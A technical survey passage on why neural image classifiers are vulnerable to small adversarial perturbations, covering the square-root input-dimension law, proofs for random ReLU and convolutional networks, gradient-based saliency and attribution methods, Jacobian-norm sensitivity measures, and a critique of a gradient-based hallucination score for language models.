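Because small changes add up across pixels, larger images should allow more damage. If every partial derivative keeps the same typical size, an image with four times as many pixel values allows four times the damage. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the derivatives are smaller for larger inputs, because networks with more inputs begin training with smaller weights. With this correction, the predicted damage grows with the square root of the input dimension $d$, the number of pixel values, rather than with $d$. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 multiplies $d$ by 64, so the corrected prediction is 8 times the damage instead of 64 times.

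Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define *adversarial damage* as the average rise in loss under an attack of a given size, and *adversarial vulnerability* as the share of images whose predicted class some perturbation of that size can change. To first order, the damage equals the linear bound averaged over images, or $\varepsilon$ times the average dual norm of the loss gradient.

### One neuron with many inputs

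The square root already appears in a single neuron with output $o = \sum_i w_i x_i$, random weights and pixel values of typical size 1. If the weights had variance 1, the output would have typical size $\sqrt d$, and signals would grow from layer to layer. Standard practice is to use a variance of $1/d$, so a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt d$ and the output has typical size 1.

The derivative of $o$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$. A sign step of size $\varepsilon$ therefore changes the output by

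$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \approx \varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation changes the output by only about $\varepsilon$, whatever the dimension. The adversarial change is still $\sqrt d$ times as large, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument.

This calculation uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Comparing it with other norms requires perturbations that look about equally strong. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon_\infty$ has an $\ell_p$ norm of $\varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set the limit for $\ell_p$ attacks to

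$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}.$$

This choice also keeps the ratio between the length of the image and the length of the perturbation the same at every resolution. If the partial derivatives have typical size $g$, the dual norm of the gradient is about $g\,d^{1/q}$, and the linear bound becomes

$$\varepsilon_p\,\|\nabla f\|_q \approx \varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}\cdot g\,d^{1/q} = \varepsilon_\infty\, g\, d,$$

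because $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The bound is the same for every norm. It stays constant only if $g$ shrinks like $1/d$, and standard initial weights make it shrink like $1/\sqrt d$.

Whether the gradient grows with the input dimension $d$ depends on the norm. If each gradient coordinate has size $g = 1/\sqrt d$, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm grows like $\sqrt d$ while its $\ell_2$ norm stays constant. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the damage therefore grows only because a perturbation with a larger $\ell_2$ norm can go unnoticed in a larger image.

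### The theorem for ReLU networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same law holds for deep ReLU networks at the start of training. They assume He initialisation, the usual choice for such networks, which gives every weight a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. Weights in different layers must be independent, and weights entering the same neuron must be uncorrelated. These conditions hold by design before training. The theorem also assumes that each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights, which is usually a good approximation.

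In the proof, the derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise. Squaring the sum and averaging over the random weights removes the cross terms between different paths, leaving the number of paths times the average squared contribution of one path.

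Suppose the network has two hidden layers with 100 and 50 units. Each pixel value reaches the logit by $100 \times 50 = 5{,}000$ paths. Each weight on a path contributes a factor equal to its variance, 2 over the number of inputs, and the one-half chance that the next unit is on cancels the 2. One path therefore adds $1/(d \times 100 \times 50)$ on average to the squared derivative, and all 5,000 together add $1/d$. The hidden layer widths cancel, as would those of any further layers. The typical derivative is $1/\sqrt d$, the same as for the single neuron.

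The derivatives of the loss are weighted sums of the logits' derivatives, so they follow the same law. The result extends to convolutional networks, in which every pixel reaches the output through nearly the same pattern of connections. It does not cover residual networks, whose skip connections add a layer's input directly to its output.

The theorem also resolves part of Tanay and Griffin's objection that a larger image gives the attacker a larger score to overcome. In a network with random weights, the score does not grow with image size because the weights are not aligned with the image. Training aligns them, and the score may then grow with image size, so this result does not necessarily apply to trained networks.

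Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, shows how training can change the gradients. It weights each of its $n$ inputs by $1/n$, which is smaller than random initial weights, and the theory predicts that enough average pooling would stop the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm from growing with $d$. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10, those with average pooling were more robust than those with max-pooling or strided convolutions (which skip positions to shrink the image). But their gradients after training were about ten times as large as predicted, and the gain in robustness was smaller than the theory implied.

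### One-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The first-order expansion also connects two defences. One trains the network on clean images together with attacked copies, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with FGSM. The other adds the size of the gradient to the loss as a penalty. If the clean and attacked images count equally, the training loss for one image is

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathcal L(x) + \mathcal L(x+\delta)\big],$$

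where $\delta$ is the step that attains the linear bound. By Taylor's theorem, $\mathcal L(x+\delta) = \mathcal L(x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla\mathcal L(x)\|_q + R(\delta)$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathcal L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla \mathcal L(x)\|_q + \tfrac12 R(\delta).$$

Without the remainder, this is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty with weight $\varepsilon/2$. Training on FGSM images thus amounts to penalizing the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, and training on one-step $\ell_2$ attacks amounts to penalizing its $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_2$ penalty is the idea behind double backpropagation, a 1991 method covered in "Training networks to be locally linear".

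Adversarial training is equivalent to a gradient penalty only to the extent that the linear estimate is accurate. During adversarial training, a network can also lower the loss without reducing its gradient, by making the remainder $R(\delta)$ strongly negative at the one step that the attack takes. It cannot lower an explicit gradient penalty this way, because the penalty depends directly on the gradient.

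### Gradient norms and vulnerability after training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order account by training many copies of one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They trained some with an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ gradient penalty, some on one-step adversarial images, and some on images from seven-step PGD, varying the strength of each method. They then attacked every network with PGD, using an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 percent of the pixel range, or about 1.3 brightness levels.

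Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever of these methods had produced them. Gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training gave nearly identical results at matching strengths, as the equivalence predicts. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties also gave very similar results after rescaling by $d^{1/p}$. Attacking with FGSM or DeepFool instead of PGD changed the measured vulnerability, but it still rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

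A single curve means that the gradient norm ranks these networks well. The linear estimate could still get the size of the change wrong, because an estimate that was always too small by the same factor would produce the same ranking. The gradient norm also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss and its gradient but not the predicted classes, so the gradient norm would be less reliable for comparing networks with different architectures or training.

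In a further experiment, on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how much the loss rose under attack. They divided this rise by $\varepsilon$ to get the average slope along the perturbation, and compared it with the gradient norm at the original image. The average slope was about twice as large, so the linear bound accounted for only about half of the rise in loss, even though $\varepsilon$ was 0.08 percent of the pixel range, a fifth of one brightness level.

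That is a large remainder for a perturbation too small to record in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still conclude that first-order effects dominate. This is fair as an account of which networks are vulnerable, but a first-order estimate of the actual rise in loss would be off by a factor of two. They suggest that the steeper slopes around each image may also explain why PGD training works better than one-step training.

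Both perturbation sizes are far below the 8 brightness levels that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so these experiments do not show how well the first-order account holds at the sizes common in robustness research.

### Larger images

To test the square-root law, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a block. They trained a separate network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength. All the networks had the same number of parameters, and the filters were spread out at larger sizes so that they covered the same part of the picture.

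After ordinary training, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient on test images grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability also rose. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every image size. PGD training reduced this growth in the gradient norm, and strong enough PGD training removed it, but accuracy had started to fall by the time it had nearly vanished. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then about the same at every size, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 by 32.

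Like Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, this test is limited because copied pixels add no new detail. A network could average each block back to a single pixel and then apply a classifier for the small image. The derivative for each copy would then be divided by the number of copies, and the $\ell_1$ norm would not grow. Since the task is no harder, the growth must come from how the networks are initialized and trained.

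A linear classifier trained by gradient descent shows one way this can happen. The copies of a pixel have the same value in every training image, so training changes their weights by the same amount and preserves the random differences between their starting weights. These differences cancel on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing each copy separately. A penalty on large weights would shrink the differences, which may be why Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, trained with such a penalty, were no easier to fool on enlarged digits.

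Gradient norms grew with $\sqrt d$ only on images the networks had not seen. As training went on, the norms rose on the test images but fell on the training images, where they stopped depending on image size even without any defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at the start of training. Stopping training early, when the loss on test images was lowest, gave networks that were noticeably less vulnerable but slightly less accurate. Gradient norms measured on training data can therefore make a network look much more robust than it is.

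Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, shrinking 256 by 256 images instead of enlarging small ones. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way. But PGD training achieved a better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the defence benefited from real detail, which copying pixels does not add.

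In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues followed the same approach with several datasets and many architectures, including some designed for robustness. As resolution rose, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate, whether they aimed at any wrong class or, in *targeted* attacks, at one chosen class. Targeted attacks needed slightly more distortion than the others, and this difference shrank as resolution rose.

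The cause remains open because some theorems trace the effect of dimension to the data instead of the network. If a class spreads fairly evenly over a high-dimensional space, almost all of its points lie close to the edge of any region that fills less than half of the space, so every classifier is vulnerable. Real photographs do not appear to meet this condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of pixel space a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so these theorems don't establish that every classifier of photographs is vulnerable. The data might still contribute in some other way.

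In another test, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) keep the image size fixed and let the PGD attack change only a random subset of the pixel values (*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*). If the network is linear, access to a tenth of the values under an $\ell_\infty$ limit should have the same effect as access to all of them with a tenth of the $\varepsilon$, because the linear bound adds up the absolute derivatives with respect to the accessible values. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the equivalent $\varepsilon$ is about a third of the original, because the length of the accessible part of the gradient shrinks with the square root of the fraction of values that are accessible.

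Godfrey and colleagues plotted attack success against $\varepsilon$ for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with different fractions of accessible values. After this rescaling, the curves nearly coincided, as predicted. Smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave the same result. This is good evidence that contributions from many pixels add up in large trained networks as they do in a linear model. The experiments do not test whether the total grows like $\sqrt d$, since all images for a given network had the same size.

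### A single gradient step in a random network

The experiments above do not bound the remainder, but it is provably small for networks with random weights. If the input has length $\sqrt d$, so that its values have typical size 1, the output of such a network and the $\ell_2$ norm of its gradient are both of order 1. If the network were linear, a step of order 1 against the gradient would change the sign of the output, and with it the predicted class. That step is about $1/\sqrt d$ times as long as the input. This is the square-root law again, now stated as the step size needed to change the class instead of the change in output that a given step causes.

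A real network is not linear, so the proof has to limit the remainder. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* does so with an inequality that holds without second derivatives:

$$|R(\delta)| \le \|\delta\|_2 \cdot \max_{\|v\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2} \|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\|_2.$$

For a step $\delta$ directly against the gradient, the linear approximation predicts that the output drops by $\|\delta\|_2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. If the gradient changes by at most half its length at $x$ within that distance, the true drop is at least half the estimate, so a step twice as long as the linear approximation predicts is enough to achieve a given drop. The main task of the proof is therefore to show that the gradient stays nearly constant.

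In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes $w\cdot x$, where $w$ has length about 1 and a random direction. A typical step of length 1 is almost at right angles to $w$ in a high-dimensional space, so it changes $w\cdot x$ by only about $1/\sqrt d$. If the activation function is smooth, the slope of each unit then barely changes. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* shows that the Hessian's norm is about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, so the function stays close to linear for perturbations much shorter than the input.

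A ReLU's slope switches between 0 and 1 only when $w\cdot x$ changes sign. For a fixed step of length 1 and the 224 by 224 colour image, the chance of this is at most about 0.08 percent per unit. In a layer of 10,000 units, about eight would switch. The step would cross several boundaries between linear regions, but the gradient would hardly change. Sotoudeh and Thakur allowed for this case. The full proof has to cover all possible steps at once, because the attacker chooses a step after seeing the weights.

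Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their attack follows the gradient in very small steps and recomputes it at each step, so the gradient has to stay large but can change direction. They also ran a small test on networks with two to eight layers, trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few times $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. For MNIST, $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is about 3.6 percent of the image's norm.

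Depth makes the analysis harder. The narrowest layer up to a given point in the network determines how much a small input change can spread there, and the constants in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* grow exponentially with the number of layers. The analysis needs some limit on depth, because the paper also proves that a random ReLU network can be so deep that its output is almost constant and it has no adversarial examples.

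The early proofs also did not work for extremely wide networks, which raised the possibility that such networks are more robust. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* rules this out. Its proof requires the network to be close to linear only along the gradient, the direction in which the attack moves, rather than in the whole surrounding region.

### From random weights to trained networks

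The simplest extension to training covers networks whose weights barely move from their starting values. Theorists study this regime, called *lazy training*, because they can prove that such networks learn. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) shows that one gradient step of relative size about $1/\sqrt d$ still flips the prediction. With high probability, every such network has an error rate of at least 90 percent under attack, however well it classifies clean inputs. In the paper's experiments, robustness improved as the weights moved further from their starting values. The theorem may therefore not apply to networks that learn new features in training.

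Other results cover more of training but restrict the data. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* cites a result by Gal Vardi and colleagues for two-layer ReLU networks that classify their whole training set correctly. It requires at most $\sqrt d$ training examples, which is only 388 for the colour image above. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies networks trained by gradient descent on inputs that fall into $k$ clusters. Almost every input has an adversarial example at a distance of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. This is roughly $1/\sqrt k$ of the input's length, so the relative size of the attack depends on the number of clusters, not the number of pixels.

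The newest theorems cover convolutional networks, again with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses the geometry of rotations in high-dimensional space to prove that adversarial examples exist, but gives no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that a single gradient step finds them, at a relative distance of about $1/\sqrt d$. That distance is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear function needs a step of that size.

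| Result | Layers | Widths | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed number | each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | many small steps |
| *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* | two | less than exponential in $d$ | smooth or ReLU | one step |
| *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* | fixed number | no exponential gap between narrowest and widest | ReLU | one step |
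| *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* | two or more | no upper limit | nearly any | one step |
| Wang and colleagues | two, after lazy training | from $d^{2.4}$ to about $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | ReLU | one step |
| Daniely | fixed number, convolutional | no upper limit | ReLU | existence only |
| Daniely and Mehalel | fixed number, convolutional | little or no growth from layer to layer | smooth, not ReLU | one step |

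None of these theorems covers transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers compute their mixing weights from the input, so a change in the input also changes how each layer combines its values. The proofs above rely on random weights that stay fixed as the input changes. Extending them to transformers would also require showing that the mixing weights change little over a short step.

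## Saliency maps and Jacobian norms as measures of sensitivity

Attacks use the gradient to choose a perturbation, but researchers also use it to measure sensitivity. The gradient at a single input indicates which pixels or words the output responds to most. Its average size over many inputs gives one sensitivity score for the whole network.

### Ranking pixels by gradient size

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of a class probability to explain a single decision. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature makes the class more or less likely, and the magnitude shows how strongly. Their main test used a Gaussian process classifier, rather than a neural network, to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations. The gradient linked the epoxide group to mutations for most compounds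 that contain it but not for steroids, and the steroid result agrees with laboratory findings from 1983. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this exception.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this idea to deep image classifiers, deriving it from the first-order Taylor expansion of a class logit. Its *saliency map* assigns each pixel the largest absolute partial derivative of the logit across the three colour channels, and takes one backward pass to compute.

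Under the linear approximation, the top-ranked pixel is the one where a small change of fixed size moves the logit most, which may not be the pixel that contributes most to the logit's current value. The toy classifier's margin is $2x_1 - x_2$, so $x_1$ always ranks first. But at the input $(0.1, 1)$, $x_1$ adds only 0.2 to the margin while $x_2$ subtracts 1. For linear models, practitioners often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to get its contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the product of gradient and input as the natural counterpart for a network.

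For text inputs, the gradient for each token is a vector with one entry per embedding coordinate, so ranking tokens by sensitivity requires reducing each vector to a single number, such as its norm. The resulting ranking reflects how the output responds to tiny shifts in the embeddings, not to replacing one word with another.

Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether the sensitive pixels lie on the object. They used the most and least salient pixels to start a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the result, and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, but they had not trained their network on object locations. The result is decent evidence that the sensitive pixels tend to lie on objects, but the contest did not test whether ranking pixels by saliency predicts changes in the output.

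### Zero gradients at inputs that matter

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of gradient rankings with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x).$$

The output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map assigns the input no importance. Yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The linear estimate of this change is $0 \times (-2) = 0$, so the remainder is the entire change. The unit is *saturated* at $x = 2$, meaning that its input is in a range where small changes do not affect the output.

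Softmax saturates when a classifier is confident. At $(5,1)$ the toy classifier has a margin of 9, and the derivative of the log probability with respect to $x_1$ is 0.00025. By the linear estimate, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the log probability by 0.0012. It actually falls by 1.31, about a thousand times as much, and the classifier switches to B. Taking the gradient of the logit, as Simonyan and colleagues did, avoids saturation in the softmax but not in the hidden units.

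Baehrens and colleagues had already discussed zero gradients. In one of their examples, three clusters of data lie in a row, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the other two. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero. The leading eigenvector of the Hessian still identifies the feature that matters, because it points along the row. In a completely flat region, such as $x > 1$ above, the Hessian is zero as well, so an explanation has to use information from further away.

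### Averaging gradients along a path

*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the input $x$ with a *baseline* $x'$ that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies the average by the difference in each feature:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

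For the saturated unit, the slope along the line from 0 to 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the input difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the true change in output.

With several inputs, the attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*. There is no remainder because the method adds up the slopes along the whole path. The computation is modest, typically 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

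The choice of baseline has a larger effect. For the toy classifier's log probability at $(1,1)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives attributions of 0.760 to $x_1$ and −0.380 to $x_2$, while a baseline of $(0,1)$ gives 1.000 and 0. Each pair correctly sums to the change in log probability from its baseline to the input, but $x_2$ counts against class A only with the first baseline. Any feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, regardless of its effect on the output, so a black baseline image always gives zero to the black pixels of a black cat.

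Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the network's output is close to zero, but more than one baseline can meet this condition. For text, they suggest an embedding of all zeros. The attributions then depend on how the network behaves at points between that vector and real embeddings, which don't correspond to any text a user could type.

The path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight-line path guarantees symmetry, meaning that interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep all the properties they wanted, except possibly symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims,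 and they prove uniqueness from different sets of requirements.

The importance of such requirements is partly a matter of taste. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$. A method from economics that averages over every order of adding the features assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

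*SmoothGrad* averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) show that this makes the map less dependent on the particular training set. They train networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compare their maps for the same image. Their upper bound on how much the map varies with the training set falls as the noise gets stronger, but their bound on its distance from the original gradient grows in proportion to the noise. They suggest stronger smoothing for discovering patterns in data, where the result should not depend on one training run, and weaker smoothing for debugging a particular network. The smoothed map is the exact gradient of the network's output averaged over the noise, so it can be stable and still misdescribe the network at the original input.

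### One number for a whole network

To compare networks, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, took the Jacobian of the class probabilities and computed its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. They averaged this norm over test images, which requires no labels. For Gaussian noise $\delta$ with a small variance $s^2$ in every input coordinate, the norm gives the expected squared change in output to first order:

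$$\mathbb E\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = s^2\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The cross terms between coordinates vanish because the noise in one is independent of the noise in the others.

"Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks" first measures the Jacobian norm on and off the data, following closed loops through the space of images for a 20-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST 128 times. Along random loops, which pass nowhere near a real digit, the norm was uniform. Along loops through three training digits, it dropped sharply near each digit. Between the digits, it was higher if they belonged to different classes, probably because a blend of a 3 and a 7 looks less like a digit than a blend of two 3s. An average over test images therefore describes only a small and unusually stable part of the input space.

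For the main experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They varied the width, depth, activation function, optimiser, learning rate and scale of the initial weights, and trained some networks on random labels. They compared only the networks that fitted their training data perfectly or almost perfectly, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10. For these, the *generalisation gap*, the difference between training and test accuracy, is the error rate on test images.

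Novak and colleagues found that networks with a larger Jacobian norm had a larger generalization gap on every dataset they considered. They show this in scatter plots and call the relationship strong, but don't give a correlation coefficient. The number of linear regions that a path crosses did not predict the gap in general, because this count depends heavily on the number of neurons.

"Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks: An Empirical Study" also compares pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Correct labels, data augmentation, ReLU activations and training on small batches each reduced both the generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm. These comparisons rule out some confounding factors, but they do not show that a smaller norm causes better generalisation. Correct labels, for example, could improve test accuracy and lower the norm through separate mechanisms.

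Some of the correlation between Jacobian norm and test error may reflect the network's confidence more than its sensitivity. The derivative of a class probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the network is undecided. A network that is unsure about many test images will therefore tend to have both a large average norm and many errors, even if its logits are no more sensitive than another network's. Novak and colleagues derive nearly this relationship by assuming that logit derivatives vary little between images. They also report that the Jacobian of the logits, which lacks this factor, predicted test performance less well.

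The same factor limits what we can learn about a single image from its norm. Most images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The network was confident in its wrong predictions for these misclassified images, and the softmax had saturated.

### Random noise and worst cases

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms can also be used to rank networks by their vulnerability to attack, but an average Jacobian norm is a much poorer guide to the damage an attack can do. Averaging over images hides the few on which the network is very sensitive. A network with a norm of 1 on each of 100 images has the same average as one with a norm of 0.5 on 99 of them and 50.5 on the last.

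The Frobenius norm also averages over directions. For a network with $d$ input coordinates and $k$ outputs, random noise of length $r$ typically changes the outputs by about $r\|J\|_F/\sqrt d$, to first order. The worst perturbation of that length changes them by at most $r\|J\|_F$ and, because the Jacobian has rank at most $k$, by at least $r\|J\|_F/\sqrt k$. The worst change is therefore between $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $\sqrt d$ times the typical one, which is 12 to 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour image and 1,000 classes. The norm alone does not determine where in this range a network falls.

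Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the difference on 16,500 ImageNet photographs. They used a *condition number*, the relative change in the logits divided by the relative change in the image:

$$\kappa = \frac{\|\delta_y\|/\|y\|}{\|\delta_x\|/\|x\|}.$$

DeepFool perturbations had an average effect of 102 on AlexNet and 117 on VGG-19, compared with below 2 and about 3 for random perturbations of the same size. The largest effects found were 651 and 825. These are not upper bounds, because an untested perturbation could have a larger effect.

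The effect of random noise is easy to study without derivatives. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to the test data many times and report an error level that the network stays below in about 95 percent of draws. This sampling includes the Taylor remainder and works for large noise, but it does not cover perturbations chosen by an attacker.

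### Measures that do not depend on scale

Like rescaling the weights, multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes the gradient norms but no decision. The logit gradient becomes ten times as large. In the toy classifier at $(1,1)$, the gradient of the probability becomes more than 400 times smaller because the softmax saturates. The same change can therefore increase one reasonable version of the Jacobian norm and decrease another.

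The condition number removes this problem for the logits, because the factor of ten appears in both $\delta_y$ and $y$ and cancels. It is still an imperfect measure of a classifier's sensitivity, because adding the same constant to every logit changes $\|y\|$, and therefore $\kappa$, without changing the softmax probabilities.

The size of a derivative depends on the scale of the inputs. Recording pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes every derivative 255 times smaller, although the images are the same. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define an *influence measure* as the largest ratio, over all perturbations, of the squared change in a chosen output to the squared change in the whole predicted distribution. They prove that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change in how the perturbation is described, including a change of units.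 This also allows a fair comparison between perturbing pixels and perturbing weights.

The influence measure does not remove the effect of rescaling the logits. For the toy classifier's log probability, the gradient cancels and the formula reduces to $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of A, so the measure depends only on the classifier's confidence.

| Measure for the toy classifier at $(1,1)$ | Original | Logits × 10 | Input units 10 times smaller |
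|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ norm of the margin's gradient | 2.24 | 22.4 | 0.224 |
| $\ell_2$ norm of the probability's gradient | 0.440 | 0.0010 | 0.0440 |
| Largest condition number of the margin | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Influence measure for the log probability | 0.368 | 0.00005 | 0.368 |
| $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary | 0.447 | 0.447 | 4.47 |

The distance to the boundary is the length of the DeepFool step, which is the margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient. It is ten times larger in the last column only because the units are smaller. The section "From gradients to a guaranteed safe distance" covers what this ratio can establish for a real network.

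### Scoring a language model's answers

The recent paper *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* applies sensitivity scores to language models' answers to try to detect *stubborn hallucinations*, false answers that a model gives confidently every time. Methods that look for disagreement among repeated answers tend to miss them. The paper's hypothesis is that small changes to the weights hardly affect a well-learned fact, because many related examples support it, while a memorised error depends on a precise setting of the weights. For a memorised error, the loss should therefore curve sharply as the weights change.

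The model first answers a question such as who directed *Inception*, and a separate program picks out the key name in the answer. The method then computes the gradient of the loss on that name with respect to the weights of the last layer block. It adds Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings, computes the gradient again, and combines the two:

$$S = \|g_{\text{clean}}\|_2\,\big(1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}})\big).$$

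A high score indicates a likely hallucination. The perturbation is in the input, but the gradient is with respect to the weights, so $S$ is not an input-gradient norm like those above.

The paper reports results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the method scored from 0.69 to 0.97 and outperformed six other methods in all 12 combinations. On questions that the models answered consistently, it scored from 0.70 to 0.78 and again had the highest score each time, once by only half a percentage point.

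These results depend on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. The figures above are based on similarity in meaning. With word overlap instead, the method came first in only 6 of the 12 combinations. The paper attributes this to correct answers being worded differently, which is plausible, but the size of the method's advantage remains uncertain.

The theory behind the score relies on two local approximations. The first is the linear estimate of how the embedding noise $\delta$ changes a hidden state, together with the assumed local Lipschitz constant, here called $K$. The second treats that change as equivalent to a small change in the last block's weights. The resulting bound on the noisy gradient is approximately

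$$\|g_{\text{noisy}}\|_2 \lesssim \lambda_{\max}\cdot\frac{\|W\|_2\,K}{\|h\|_2}\cdot\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature with respect to the weights, $W$ is a weight matrix in the last block and $h$ is the hidden state entering it. The paper treats the middle factor as a constant of the model and attributes large gradients to $\lambda_{\max}$. But $K$ is a local constant and can differ from question to question, so a large gradient could also mean that the earlier layers amplify noise more for that question.

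The noise is also far too large for a local argument to apply. At the default setting, its norm is about 8 times that of the embeddings for Llama-2-7B, 14 times for Llama-3-8B and 47 times for Mistral-7B. Noise this large nearly obscures the question, and $K$ would have to hold over a region much larger than the embeddings. The paper takes the method's success at this scale as evidence that the sharpness extends over a wide region. A simpler reading is that the score measures how much the gradient depends on the question at all. Adding a short phrase to the prompt instead of noise worked about as well, which suggests that the signal does not require small, continuous perturbations.

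Another gap in the derivation is that it assumes the clean gradient is zero. The score is multiplied by the norm of that gradient, so it would then be zero for every answer. In practice this norm tends to be larger when the model assigns the name a lower probability, so confidence affects the score here too.

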